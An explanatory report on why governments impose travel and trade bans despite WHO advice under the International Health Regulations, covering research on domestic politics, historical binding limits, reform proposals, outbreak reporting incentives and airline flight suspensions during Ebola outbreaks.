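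The difference matters under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations. A government can cite a sound scientific principle for an entry ban, so the ban should survive the argument that bans are unscientific. The government would find it harder to show that no milder measure was enough.

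## Why do states ignore the advice?

Governments ignore WHO's travel advice mainly because a ban looks protective at home, does most of its harm to other countries, and goes unpunished. Most of the statistical evidence supports this explanation, though studies differ on which governments are most likely to impose bans. Genuine caution also plays a part, but it is hard to distinguish from political motives because both lead to the same ban. WHO's emergency declarations may also encourage bans, since many governments restrict travel within days of one.

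### What each explanation predicts

The main explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Why a government restricts travel | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic politics | Leaders get credit for visible protection and bear few of the costs | More bans where leaders depend on voters and expect blame for an outbreak |
| Honest disagreement | The government sees more risk, or wants more precaution, than WHO | More bans where the disease is likely to arrive or hospitals are weak, whatever the political system |
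| Distrust of WHO | Leaders doubt its competence or independence | Governments disregard WHO's warnings as well as its travel advice |
| Imitation | Governments copy neighbours or allies | Bans cluster by region and follow early movers |
| Hostility to migration | Closing the border fits existing policy | Earlier and longer bans by nationalist or border-focused governments |
| No penalties | Ignoring the advice costs nothing | More bans by states with little to fear from retaliation |

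### Bans as political cover

Much of the statistical work comes from Catherine Worsnop, a political scientist at the University of Maryland. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016), she examined the 2009 swine flu emergency, when 47 of WHO's 193 member states imposed trade or travel barriers against its advice. She argued that barriers give leaders political cover. If the disease gets in and people die, a government with a ban can claim it did all it could. An elected government with a weak health system needs this cover most, because it is likely to handle an outbreak badly and voters can punish it.

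Worsnop counted a health system as strong if the country could diagnose influenza A before the outbreak, and measured democracy on a standard scale from −10 to 10. Among countries with a score of 7, a weak health system raised the estimated probability of a barrier by 28 percentage points. El Salvador, for example, had a 38% chance of imposing one, compared with 10% for Colombia, which was equally democratic but had a stronger health system. In countries with scores below 4, the health system made no clear difference. The result held when she accounted for wealth, trade, air links and several other factors.

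Democracies with weak health systems also imposed barriers faster than those with strong ones. Among democracies with a score of 7, those with weak systems were about five times as likely to impose a barrier on any given day. Worsnop took this speed as a sign that leaders were anticipating public anger, since it had had little time to build.

Jordan is her most striking example. It imported very little American pork, all of it frozen or heat-treated. In May 2009 it banned only fresh American pork, which affected none of these imports, and publicised the ban in the press. An agriculture official attributed the ban to "public pressure and fear". Colombia also considered a pork ban but dropped it after its pork industry objected.

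This study is weaker evidence about travel bans than about trade bans. Of the 47 states, 42 restricted imports of meat or live animals, and only six took measures against travellers or flights. A pork ban disrupts far fewer people than a closed border. Worsnop treats the role of democracy as evidence of political motives, because a weak health system is just as dangerous in a dictatorship. But the same pattern would appear if elected governments took their citizens' safety more seriously.

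### Do WHO's declarations set off bans?

Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, examined when states imposed restrictions during the West African Ebola epidemic. She found 44 states with restrictions, while Rhymer and Speare, using different sources and dates, counted 58. Only Gambia and Bahrain had acted before WHO declared the emergency in August 2014, although Guinea had reported its first cases in March. Almost half of the 44 acted within about two weeks of the declaration.

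During those two weeks, about 1.3 more states a day imposed barriers than at other times, with cases held constant. Neither cases nor deaths predicted when states would act. More media coverage was associated with more barriers, but the declaration still had an effect when Worsnop controlled for coverage. A second wave of barriers followed in October, after a nurse caught Ebola in Texas, so WHO's declaration was not the only trigger.

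Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, found the same pattern in COVID-19. They recorded the day each state imposed its first restriction, up to late March 2020. In the three days after WHO declared the emergency, about 14 more states a day imposed their first restriction than on other days. After Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, the increase was about seven states a day. Comparing the few days before and after each announcement gave a similar result. Antigua and Barbuda, Japan and the United States cited WHO's declaration when they announced their restrictions.

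The timing does not prove that the declaration caused all these bans. The United States announced its entry ban the day after the declaration and Australia followed a day later, so some governments may have been copying them. The declaration also explains less if many states had already acted, and the number that had is uncertain. Worsnop and her co-authors found that only 27 states, or 14%, had imposed restrictions before the declaration, but they left out the countries of Europe's passport-free Schengen area, which had stopped issuing visas in China the day before it. A later count by Grépin and colleagues is much higher, at roughly two fifths, though it includes travel warnings.

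Nor does every declaration lead to bans. Few states restricted trade or travel when WHO declared an emergency over Zika in 2016.

Worsnop and colleagues explain the pattern using political science's distinction between coordination and cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, governments want the same result and only need to know what to do, so good advice is enough. In a cooperation problem, all of them would be better off if nobody imposed needless bans, but each has a short-term reason to impose its own. Many governments face a cooperation problem, which WHO's advice doesn't address. A declaration then makes a ban more tempting, because it confirms that the danger is serious but gives governments no new reason to hold back.

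### Border politics and nationalism

*Pandemic Response as Border Politics* (Kenwick and Simmons, 2020) compares states' COVID-19 measures with their "border orientation", meaning their commitment to the structures and symbols of border control. States that had invested more in physical border controls before the pandemic tended to restrict travel more during it, but their domestic measures were no stricter, and perhaps less strict. 186 countries restricted travel, while only 127 had social distancing rules.

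According to The World (2020), an American public radio programme, Kenwick and Simmons also found that border-oriented states acted earlier and kept their restrictions longer, even when the virus was already spreading domestically. Some evidence suggested that border controls replaced more costly domestic measures. This fits a political explanation, since foreigners bear much of the burden of a closed border and cannot vote. But investment in border posts does not necessarily reflect hostility to migrants, and a state with many guards and barriers may simply find it easier to close its border.

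Worsnop tested the role of nationalism more directly in *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre* (2025), where "security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. She focused on the weeks before 29 February 2020, when WHO softened its travel advice. After accounting for the risk that the virus would spread, she found that nationalist governments were more likely to restrict travel and did so sooner, but were slower to adopt the domestic measures that WHO recommended.

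That delay is some of the best evidence that honest caution is not the whole explanation. A government that was simply more worried about the virus should have acted faster at home too. However, nationalist leaders may have had other reasons to dislike domestic restrictions.

American policy on Ebola also fits this account. In October 2014, around 70% of Americans wanted stricter border measures, but President Obama did not ban travellers from West Africa. In 2026, the Trump administration imposed a ban the day after WHO's declaration. The United States had a strong health system both times, so Worsnop's theory about swine flu explains Obama's restraint better than Trump's ban. The change of government is a more obvious explanation, although COVID-19 also occurred between the two decisions.

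Public demand for closed borders does not seem to depend much on the disease. *No Entry in a Pandemic* (Kobayashi, Cilizoglu and Heinrich, 2024) reports survey experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States in which a greater pandemic threat only mildly increased support for border closures.

### Honest disagreement and distrust of WHO

Many governments that gave WHO reasons for their COVID-19 restrictions cited weak health systems. This may have been an excuse, but their health systems often were weak. Worsnop cites research by Bickley and colleagues, who found that countries with more international connections were more likely to restrict travel, and that this link was weaker where government was more effective. Both results would be expected if governments were responding to real vulnerability.

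Some disputes were about the facts. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* recounts that one country quarantined visitors from North America that year and defended this by pointing out that the United States and Mexico were not screening travellers. The US government replied that WHO did not advise such screening because it would do little to slow the virus.

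A government can also accept WHO's evidence and still reasonably want a ban, because WHO has more to consider than the safety of one country. In Devex's *Why WHO doesn't like travel bans*, the sociologist Nitsan Chorev explains that WHO fears countries will stop reporting new viruses if reports immediately lead to travel bans. WHO therefore has a good reason to oppose even a ban that would protect the country imposing it.

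WHO's advice also varies little between emergencies, so a health minister learns little from it about the current disease. According to Worsnop and colleagues, polio was the only emergency between 2005 and 2022 in which WHO recommended a border measure other than exit screening.

Nobody seems to have tested across countries whether distrust of WHO leads to bans. The timing of the bans is evidence against general distrust, since a government that thought WHO incompetent would have had little reason to act on its emergency declaration. But a government may trust the declaration and not the travel advice, or use the declaration to justify a ban it already wanted. The Trump administration, for example, cited WHO's declaration in January 2020 but halted US funding for WHO in April.

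### Imitation and the lack of penalties

The evidence on imitation is mixed. In 2009, a state was no more likely to impose barriers when more of its neighbours had them. In the first two weeks after the 2014 declaration, being in Africa was the only national characteristic that predicted a barrier. African governments may have been copying one another, but they were also closer to the outbreak. In 2020, so many states acted at once that it is hard to tell which were copying others.

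Worsnop also checked whether fear of the United States kept governments from imposing barriers in 2009, when most barriers targeted American goods. States that depended more on American trade or economic aid were no less likely to impose barriers, and states that received more American military aid were more likely to. This is a weak test of whether penalties work, because the United States issued warnings but does not seem to have retaliated against anyone.

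WHO could publicly criticise governments that ignore its advice, but it rarely does, probably because it depends on them for money and cooperation. States hit by a ban do not seem to have used the dispute procedure in Article 56 either.

The lack of penalties helps explain why states so often yield to domestic pressure instead of following WHO advice. It cannot explain why one country imposes a ban and its neighbour does not, because neither faces a penalty.

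### Which explanations survive?

Domestic politics is the best-supported explanation for why states ignore WHO's advice, and hostility to foreigners seems to be one form of it. Genuine caution remains a partial explanation, especially for countries with weak hospitals. General distrust of WHO is the least supported explanation, and it is still unclear how much imitation of other states matters.

The studies conflict on which countries are most likely to exceed WHO's advice. Richer countries were somewhat more likely to impose barriers in 2009, while low-income countries were more likely to close their borders in 2020. The measures were very different, since a country gives up much less by banning pork than by closing its border. The two political findings are easier to reconcile, because an elected government that fears blame and a nationalist one that distrusts foreigners can both gain from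 a ban.

All these comparisons are observational, and Worsnop wrote or co-wrote most of them. Governments rarely publish the discussions that led to a ban, so researchers have to infer motives from who acted and when.

### Why would a government hide an outbreak?

A government that discovers an outbreak has to guess how other governments will react. Reporting the outbreak can bring medical help, but it can also bring trade and travel sanctions (Laxminarayan and Malani 2009).

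Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that reporting brings aid worth 3 and that a ban would cause a loss of 10. If the government puts the chance of a ban at *p*, reporting is worth 3 − 10*p* on average. Concealment is worth 0, assuming for now that nobody finds out.

| Expected chance of a ban | Average value of reporting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 − 2 = 1 | Report |
| 30% | 3 − 3 = 0 | Either |
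| 50% | 3 − 5 = −2 | Conceal |

More aid can change the answer. If aid were worth 6, reporting would be worth 1 even with a 50% chance of a ban.

A greater risk of discovery also encourages governments to report. Suppose a concealed outbreak has a 50% chance of becoming known anyway, in which case the government gets no aid and faces the same 50% chance of a ban. The government then loses 2.5 on average by concealing the outbreak and 2 by reporting it, so reporting is the better choice. WHO's ability to use press reports and other unofficial sources matters because it makes discovery more likely. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* makes the same point about SARS.

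The calculation leaves out the harm an uncontrolled outbreak does at home, which is a strong reason to ask for help. It also treats concealment as a deliberate lie, but a government can get much the same result by not looking very hard. Laxminarayan and Malani note that the threat of sanctions discourages countries from searching for outbreaks as well as reporting them.

### Do expected bans delay reporting?

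Data on how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 provide some evidence that unwillingness to report caused delays, in addition to weak surveillance. The two causes are hard to distinguish from outside, because a country that reports late may have hidden the outbreak or missed it.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* offers a more direct test, using reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. A large outbreak in 1987, linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, led to stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims. Reporting then fell, especially among countries that had previously reported few cases. After 1996, when a new scheme supplied vaccine to countries with outbreaks, reporting rose among countries that had not reported before. Governments thus seem to have responded both to the drawbacks of reporting and to the aid it could bring. A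 vaccination requirement is much milder than a travel ban, though, and the study covers only one disease.

Fear of travel bans does not always prevent prompt reporting. South Africa reported Omicron quickly, but its scientists were about to announce the variant anyway, so the government could not have kept it quiet for long.

### Why do many states comply?

About three quarters of states imposed no barriers during the swine flu and West African Ebola emergencies, even though they faced no penalty for imposing them. Some of these states were probably not acting on WHO's advice, since a country with few travellers from the affected region may never have considered a ban.

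Other states had their own reasons to agree with WHO. Colombia's pork importers stood to lose money from a ban. Democracies with strong health systems were less likely to impose barriers if they imported a lot of pork. Countries with a stronger commitment to the rule of law at home were also less likely to impose barriers in 2009.

Canada followed WHO's advice in early 2020. Its chief public health officer said that Canada had signed the Regulations and would "be called to account if we do anything different", according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Nobody had the power to punish Canada, so concern for its reputation seems to have kept it compliant for a while. Some provincial premiers blamed the delay in restricting entry for spreading the virus, and a few provinces introduced their own travel restrictions. By the end of March, Canada had restricted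 entry, as every other state had.

### When does non-binding advice work?

Advice works best when a government wants to do the sensible thing but does not know what that is, because it then needs WHO's expertise. In 2026, for example, WHO warned laboratories that a common test could not detect the Bundibugyo virus, and governments had no political reason to keep using a test that missed it.

Advice can also give states a focal point, meaning an option that each chooses because it expects the others to choose it. This is most useful when governments mainly want to act as other governments do. A government can more easily keep its border open if its neighbours are doing the same. The advice has to be clear for this to work, and WHO's travel advice often was not. States can also quickly stop following the advice once large countries abandon it.

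Officials can cite WHO's advice to justify resisting pressure for a ban, as Canada's did, but this does not always work. Eaton and Humphreys (2020) describe in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* how Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman, told a government committee on 3 February 2020 that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China.

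In survey experiments, support for travel bans fell when people heard that WHO advised against them. But opposition politicians who criticised a ban often damaged their own reputations, even when experts agreed with them. That gives politicians a reason to stay silent, so the public may rarely hear the advice from anyone it listens to.

Worsnop and colleagues suggest ways to discourage states from ignoring the advice without making it binding. WHO could consistently ask governments for their reasons, assess them, and publicly praise or criticise governments' actions. An independent group could track restrictions during an outbreak, which would spare WHO some of the conflict with the states that fund it.

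## Have binding limits worked better?

Binding limits on border measures do not seem to have worked better than the World Health Organization's (WHO) advice. From 1951 to 2007, international law limited what states could do at their borders to keep out certain diseases, yet many states exceeded those limits when Peru reported cholera in 1991 and India reported plague in 1994. They faced no penalty, so we can learn little from these cases about how limits backed by penalties would work. In negotiations from 2022 to 2024, states rejected proposals to make WHO's recommendations binding.

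### The maximum measures of 1951 and 1969

The 1951 regulations and the 1969 version that replaced them set out, for each disease they covered, what a state could demand of ships, aircraft, travellers and goods. Under Article 24 of the 1969 text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, these were "the maximum measures applicable to international traffic, which a State may require". The 1951 rules had a nearly identical clause. The regulations covered six diseases in 1951 and three by the 1980s.

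The limits were specific. If a traveller might have been exposed to plague, officials could monitor them for six days, the incubation period in the rules. Officials had to let the traveller move about freely during that time unless the risk of infection was exceptionally serious. They could not require plague vaccination for entry.

*Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law, explains that the maximum measures were based on the best available scientific evidence. They were also meant to reassure governments that reporting an outbreak would not ruin their trade.

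On paper, the legal remedies were stronger than today's. A state could take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice, whereas arbitration under the current International Health Regulations (IHR) needs both sides' consent. The World Health Assembly also had to approve any reservation, a state's declaration that it would not accept part of the rules. Cuba and India wanted to treat a whole country as infected whenever it reported yellow fever, and the Assembly let them do so for only three years. But no state seems to have taken a dispute over travel or trade measures to the Court.

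### Cholera in Peru and plague in Surat

Peru's cholera epidemic began in January 1991. By 9 February, hospitals had admitted 1,859 patients and 66 people had died. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable Peruvian food, while Argentina banned Peruvian fish and suspended a football match. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) reports that the European Community boycotted all Peruvian fish within two weeks of the outbreak's start. In April, WHO and CDC pointed out that no one had ever traced a cholera outbreak to imported food.

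In September 1994, doctors in the Indian city of Surat saw patients with what looked like pneumonic plague. Officials announced an outbreak at once rather than wait a week for laboratory confirmation. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. India notified WHO, examined departing travellers with suspicious symptoms and fumigated cargo. WHO asked other countries not to restrict travel or trade, but many imposed restrictions anyway.

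| | What the 1969 rules allowed | What some states did |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | No closing of airports to aircraft for health reasons, with a narrow exception for yellow fever | Countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean stopped flights to and from India |
| Goods | Measures only on goods from infected areas that officials had reason to think were contaminated | Italy embargoed all Indian goods; Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stopped importing Indian food |
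| Travellers | Medical examination, monitoring of people who might have been exposed, and isolation in serious cases | Some countries sent healthy Peruvians and Indians home |

These measures were much easier to identify as breaches than today's travel bans. The rules did not allow an embargo on all Indian goods, so nobody had to decide whether a milder alternative would have protected Italy well enough.

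The losses were large, although the estimates are rough. Cash and Narasimhan cite more than $770 million in lost trade for Peru in 1991, and another $150 million for its tourist industry. *WHO announces global plan for cholera control* estimated the loss to the whole Peruvian economy that year at up to $1 billion, but this included health care and unemployment as well as lost exports and tourism.

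The trade figure for Peru is hard to verify. Early export losses listed in the Los Angeles Times (1991) total only $8.7 million for eight kinds of product by 10 April. Other products and later months would have to account for nearly all of the rest. Some buyers may also have cancelled orders out of fear, without any government telling them to.

Most estimates put India's total losses from the reported outbreak above $2 billion, including the effects of panic at home and lost tourism. India reported 876 cases and 52 deaths. A later Indian study found that none of the cases met WHO's laboratory standard for plague, though a WHO team did find evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat. Peru and Vietnam had more confirmed plague cases than India in 1993 and 1994, and nobody restricted travel or trade with them because of it, so the alarming television pictures from Surat probably mattered more than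 the number of cases.

The two cases show that binding limits did not prevent serious violations, but not that states obeyed the old rules less often than they follow WHO's advice now. Between a quarter and a third of states exceeded the advice in 2009 and 2014, but there seems to be no comparable count for 1991 or 1994. Cash and Narasimhan note that many countries did respond appropriately.

### Why the 2005 revision dropped the limits

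The Health Assembly ordered a revision of the rules in 1995. The briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions* attributes the decision to poor compliance during the outbreaks in Peru and India and the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire (now the DRC). Ebola was not on the rules' list of diseases, so the maximum measures did not cover it.

Extending the rules to all diseases made fixed limits impractical. Experts could decide in advance what to do about cholera, whose transmission they had understood for a century, but not about a disease nobody had seen yet. WHO first tried grouping diseases by symptoms, such as acute respiratory illness, but two diseases with the same symptoms can require very different border measures.

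Recommendations solved this problem because WHO could write them for each event and change them as it learned more. The negotiators combined them with general conditions for any stricter measure, and those conditions became Article 43.

A flexible system could still have been binding. In 1995, experts whom WHO consulted suggested letting the organization prohibit extreme measures until an expert panel had approved them. A 1998 draft proposed an arbitration committee whose rulings would bind states. Governments instead agreed to explain their border measures to WHO without having to get its permission, and they made arbitration voluntary.

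### The attempt to make recommendations binding

COVID-19 reopened the question. The United States proposed a broad package of amendments in January 2022, but in May the Health Assembly agreed only on a shorter timetable for future amendments. It also invited all states to submit proposals, and they submitted more than 300.

Two of the proposals would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definitions of temporary and standing recommendations. WHO's *Reference document* sets out the proposals without naming the governments behind them. Another would have committed states to following WHO's recommendations during an emergency.

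Other proposals aimed to limit states' discretion under Article 43. One would have let WHO recommend that a state change or withdraw an excessive measure, and given the state two weeks to do so. The state could have asked for reconsideration, but the Emergency Committee's decision would have been final.

A Review Committee of independent experts assessed the proposals. It thought that deleting "non-binding" would change little by itself, because a recommendation is still advice in the ordinary sense of the word. Together with the other proposals, however, the deletion could be read as an attempt to make the advice compulsory. According to WHO, the committee thought this would require fundamentally rethinking what recommendations are and how WHO adopts them. The committee advised against it and added that recommendations "may work better if they are not mandatory" during an emergency.

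The Director-General can issue recommendations within days, on the advice of experts he has chosen himself. Few governments would accept orders about their borders from an official with that much freedom. They would probably demand a vote or a right of appeal first, and either would take time.

States also disagreed about the direction of reform. Some wanted tighter control of national measures, but one proposal would have told states and WHO to "exercise precaution" with unknown pathogens, which would have made an early travel ban easier to defend. The Review Committee urged care with this proposal because the Regulations are meant to rest on evidence.

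The Health Assembly adopted the final package by consensus, so proposals that a determined group of states opposed were unlikely to survive. "Non-binding" stayed in both definitions. The only change to Article 43 was the added option of consulting through the Director-General.

Eleven states rejected even this modest package. Four of them, including the United States, seem to have objected mainly because they saw it as a threat to their sovereignty. Binding recommendations would presumably have led more states to reject it.

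### What the implementation committee can do

The United States and the European Union wanted a body that would look more closely at whether states complied. The Health Assembly instead created the States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the Regulations, which is closer to what African states had proposed. The committee is meant to help states cooperate and learn from one another, and it has a subcommittee for technical advice. It must meet at least once every two years, and its first meeting was due by September 2026.

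The committee gives governments more time to discuss the Regulations than the Health Assembly, which usually has only a few hours a year for them. The committee could, for example, compare how countries screened travellers during the Ebola emergency and ask why some chose bans. But it cannot order a state to attend, answer or change anything.

It is also unclear whether states that rejected the 2024 amendments may take part in the committee. The new article opens it to all parties to the Regulations, but those states have not accepted the article. They include Canada and the United States, whose Ebola bans would be among the most useful to discuss.

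### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is not yet in force. It cannot open for signature until governments adopt an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and other products that result, as WHO explained in February 2026. Talks on the annex had advanced by 20 July but were unfinished, according to WHO (2026). Once the agreement opens for signature, it needs sixty ratifications to take effect.

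The agreement would not let WHO order a state to close its borders or to open them. A clause provides that nothing in the agreement lets WHO or its Director-General direct national laws or policies, or require states to "ban or accept travellers", mandate vaccinations, impose lockdowns or take other specific actions. The negotiators included this clause largely because opponents had claimed that the treaty would let WHO do these things.

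### Could the Security Council order borders open?

The UN Security Council has the strongest legal power available. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose measures that bind all UN members once it finds a threat to international peace. It can also set general rules quickly. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

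In Resolution 2177 (2014), the Security Council appealed to states to lift their Ebola restrictions and found that the epidemic was a threat to international peace and security. This finding would have allowed it to use Chapter VII, but it did not order states to do anything.

Australia, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution. Less than six weeks later, it stopped assessing visa applications from the affected countries.

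A binding Security Council order would have been harder to ignore but much harder to adopt. It would have needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In 2026, the United States could have vetoed any order to lift its own Ebola ban. The Council can also be slow. It did not adopt its first resolution on COVID-19 until July 2020, largely because China and the United States disagreed over whether to mention WHO.

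### The aviation model

Civil aviation uses standards that fall between binding orders and advice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts them under the Chicago Convention of 1944 on matters such as pilot licences and aircraft safety. A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must immediately tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO informs the other states. ICAO also issues recommended practices, but states have no duty to report differences from those.

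The reporting duty in Article 43 is already fairly similar to the duty to file differences with ICAO. States have often neglected to report under Article 43, and they don't always file their differences with ICAO either.

Aviation standards have more influence mainly because ignoring them can be expensive. If a country's safety standards fall below ICAO's minimum, other countries don't have to recognise its pilots' licences or its aircraft's safety certificates, and its airlines may lose routes. A government that bans travellers from the DRC faces no similar penalty, because most of the harm falls on the DRC.

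WHO could still borrow part of the system by asking every state to declare which recommendations it would not follow, and publishing the answers. Having to admit this openly would not stop a popular ban, but it might discourage some governments from keeping one they could no longer justify.

### Would binding force help?

Clear binding limits would make it easier to tell when a state had broken the rules. They would also help officials who want to resist public pressure for a ban, since those officials could say that the law forbids it, not just that WHO advises against it. An affected state could ask for a ruling without having to prove that a milder measure would have worked.

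A ruling would not reopen the border by itself, though. Völkerrechtsblog's *Creating Legal Effects for the WHO's International Health Regulations (2005)* points out that a national measure remains in force even when it violates the Regulations, so someone would have to persuade the government or a national court to lift it. Peru complained about its treatment in 1991 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) forerunner, but trade disputes usually take far longer than an outbreak.

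The best argument against making WHO's recommendations binding is that WHO may be wrong. If its January 2020 advice against COVID-19 travel restrictions had been binding, New Zealand's early restrictions on travel from China and the Pacific islands' early border closures would have been illegal.

Making WHO's recommendations binding could also slow its declarations. Governments would lobby harder against a declaration that came with orders about their borders, and the Director-General would have more reason to wait for certainty. Tedros declared the 2026 Ebola emergency without waiting for the Emergency Committee, which would have been much harder to defend if his accompanying advice had bound all 197 parties.

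States could respond to stricter rules by refusing to join or by joining with reservations. They could also weaken the rules during negotiations, for instance by adding a national security exception that a government could invoke whenever it liked. If the most important countries would reject a strict rule, a weaker one that every country accepts may do more.

The case for binding rules is stronger for procedure than for the bans. A duty to report a measure, publish the reasons and set an end date does not depend on WHO being right about the disease, and outsiders can easily check whether a state has complied. Article 43 already contains some of these duties, but breaking them would need to bring consequences, or at least publicity, for them to have much effect.

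### Paying countries that report outbreaks

Another approach is to accept that some governments will impose bans and to compensate the countries harmed. Cash and Narasimhan suggested that the WTO run a fund, on WHO's recommendations, for countries that lost money after an outbreak. They also wanted international organisations to help those countries claim compensation through trade procedures.

In the earlier example, a government deciding whether to report an outbreak did better by concealing it, because reporting brought aid worth 3 but a 50% chance of a ban that would cost 10. If a fund covered half the loss, a ban would cost the government 5, and reporting would be worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, compared with 0 for concealment. The fund would have to cover at least 40% of the loss to make reporting at least as attractive as concealment.

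The Pandemic Fund, which WHO and the World Bank founded, awarded a little over $1.2 billion in its first three rounds of grants, according to WHO. The grants pay for surveillance, laboratories and training in 98 countries, not for lost trade, and they total less than India's estimated losses in 1994.

A compensation fund would also need rules on which losses to cover. Tourists may stay away because of a ban, because they fear the disease, or because the affected government has closed its own cities. The rules would also have to say whether to pay a country that, as in the Indian case, reported an outbreak in good faith but could not confirm the cases in a laboratory. Refusing to pay would encourage governments to delay reporting until they were certain.

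Fixed payments would be simpler because the fund would not have to calculate the actual loss. It could pay a set amount once WHO had verified a prompt report and a certain number of countries had imposed bans. But the conditions for payment would need care. The World Bank's earlier pandemic insurance paid nothing during the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the DRC because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country.

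Compensation could make bans more common if it made governments feel less guilty about imposing them. Charging the countries that impose unjustified bans would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which bans were unjustified, and those countries would have to agree to pay. A fund financed by regular contributions would not require such an agreement during an outbreak.

Developing countries asked for a new fund during the 2022–2024 negotiations, mainly to help them carry out the Regulations. They got a mechanism that coordinates existing funding and is meant to attract more. No government has to contribute to it, and a country subjected to a travel ban has no guarantee of compensation from it.

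## What can advice to states do when private firms decide?

Advice to states binds a private firm only if a government has legal power over the firm and chooses to use it. In 2014 and 2026, airlines stopped flying to countries with Ebola although the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted flights to continue, and the International Health Regulations (IHR) gave nobody the power to order the airlines to resume. The most capable AI systems also belong to a few private companies, which are usually the first to learn when something goes wrong. But in an AI emergency, a company would probably need to stop or disclose something, and a government can order that more easily than it can order an airline to fly.

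### The airlines that stopped flying in 2014

On 20 July 2014, Patrick Sawyer, a Liberian-American official, flew from Monrovia to Lagos with ASKY, an airline based in Togo. He died of Ebola on 25 July, and airlines began suspending flights within days.

| Airline | Route and start of suspension | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Arik Air (Nigeria) | Liberia and Sierra Leone, 28 July | Precaution after Sawyer's death |
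| ASKY | Liberia and Sierra Leone, 29 July | Safety of passengers and staff |
| Emirates | Guinea, 2 August | Safety of passengers and crew |
| British Airways | Liberia and Sierra Leone, 5 August | Worsening public health situation |
| Korean Air | Kenya, 20 August | Keeping Ebola out of South Korea |
| Kenya Airways | Liberia and Sierra Leone, 20 August | Advice from Kenya's health ministry |
| Air France | Sierra Leone, 28 August | Request from the French government |
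| Delta | Liberia, 31 August | Weak demand |

The first four airlines had stopped flying before WHO declared the emergency on 8 August, so they were not defying its recommendations. Korean Air's decision is the hardest to defend, because Kenya had no cases. Kenya Airways and Air France were following their own governments, so state influence over airlines can also work against WHO's advice.

Airlines had serious concerns about their crews. Air France staff petitioned against the flights, and the airline let crew members refuse to work on them. Very few aircraft could evacuate an Ebola patient, so an airline also had to consider what would happen to a pilot who fell ill in Freetown. Insurance may have mattered for the same reason, although no large airline seems to have publicly cited it as the main factor.

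Brussels Airlines and Royal Air Maroc kept flying. Royal Air Maroc said its reason was solidarity, not business. Brussels Airlines had to rearrange some flights when Senegal, where its crews stopped over, closed its airports to traffic from the affected countries.

Aid workers came to depend on the two remaining airlines, and the United Nations started its own air service to move staff around the region.

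### What the Regulations require of carriers

The Regulations bind states, so their rules for airlines take effect through national law. Under Article 24, states must take "all practicable measures" to ensure that operators of ships, aircraft and other vehicles comply with the health measures "recommended by WHO and adopted by the State Party", tell travellers about them, and keep their vehicles free of sources of infection. The 2024 amendments, as published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service, clarified that the measures can apply during boarding and disembarking as well as on board.

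A WHO recommendation therefore binds an airline only after a state adopts it, and even then the duty covers only health measures. Running a scheduled flight is not a health measure, so Article 24 does not require a state to keep its airlines flying.

Other articles do not cover an airline's own decision to stop flying. Article 28 generally bars states from turning aircraft away for health reasons, but it has no effect on an airline that chooses not to fly. Article 43 requires states to justify their excess measures, but an airline that suspends a route does not have to explain its decision to WHO. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO's recommendations must take into account, as appropriate, the need to help health workers travel and to keep supply chains open. Both depend on airlines, but WHO still addresses its recommendations to states.

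The rules work better for reporting illness. Pilots must tell the airport before landing if someone on board seems to have an infectious disease. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has a similar rule in its standards. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, has built the duty into its instructions for cabin crew, and its *Guidance Note on Ebola Disease (Bundibugyo Virus)* (2026) reproduces them. The rule costs airlines little and helps protect their staff, so they have few reasons to resist it.

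### How WHO tried to reach the airlines

In August 2014, WHO formed a task force with ICAO, IATA and other travel organisations. On 18 August they jointly stated that the risk of catching Ebola on a flight was low and that WHO did not recommend general travel bans. Ten days later, Air France stopped flying to Freetown at the French government's request.

WHO addressed the problem more directly in its interim advice of 17 May 2026. It told governments to work with airlines and the tourism industry "to ensure that they do not exceed WHO's advice on international traffic". But many governments can only ask an airline to comply, so working with it may not be enough to ensure that it does.

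The instruction's status was also unclear. PAHO passed it on to governments in the Americas as advice "in effect under the International Health Regulations", but WHO had not yet issued any temporary recommendations. When WHO issued them on 22 May, it left the instruction out. It asked distant states to coordinate with transport companies on handling suspected cases and tracing contacts, but not on keeping routes open. Even after that, ICAO repeated the instruction as current advice in a text carried by Asian Aviation's *ICAO* (2026).

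ICAO backed WHO three days after the declaration, stating in *Ebola Virus Disease (Bundibugyo)* (2026) that air travel could continue safely with proper precautions. It then urged flight operators as well as governments to follow guidelines developed after COVID-19, according to Global Issues' *International airlines urged to stick to safety measures in wake of Ebola* (2026). WHO also meant its technical note of 26 May for both transport operators and health authorities, according to its overview.

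On 27 May, IATA endorsed WHO's position on flight suspensions, for much the same reasons. It added that suspensions had "no proven epidemiological benefit". That claim is too strong, because models for 2014 found that suspensions delayed the disease's spread.

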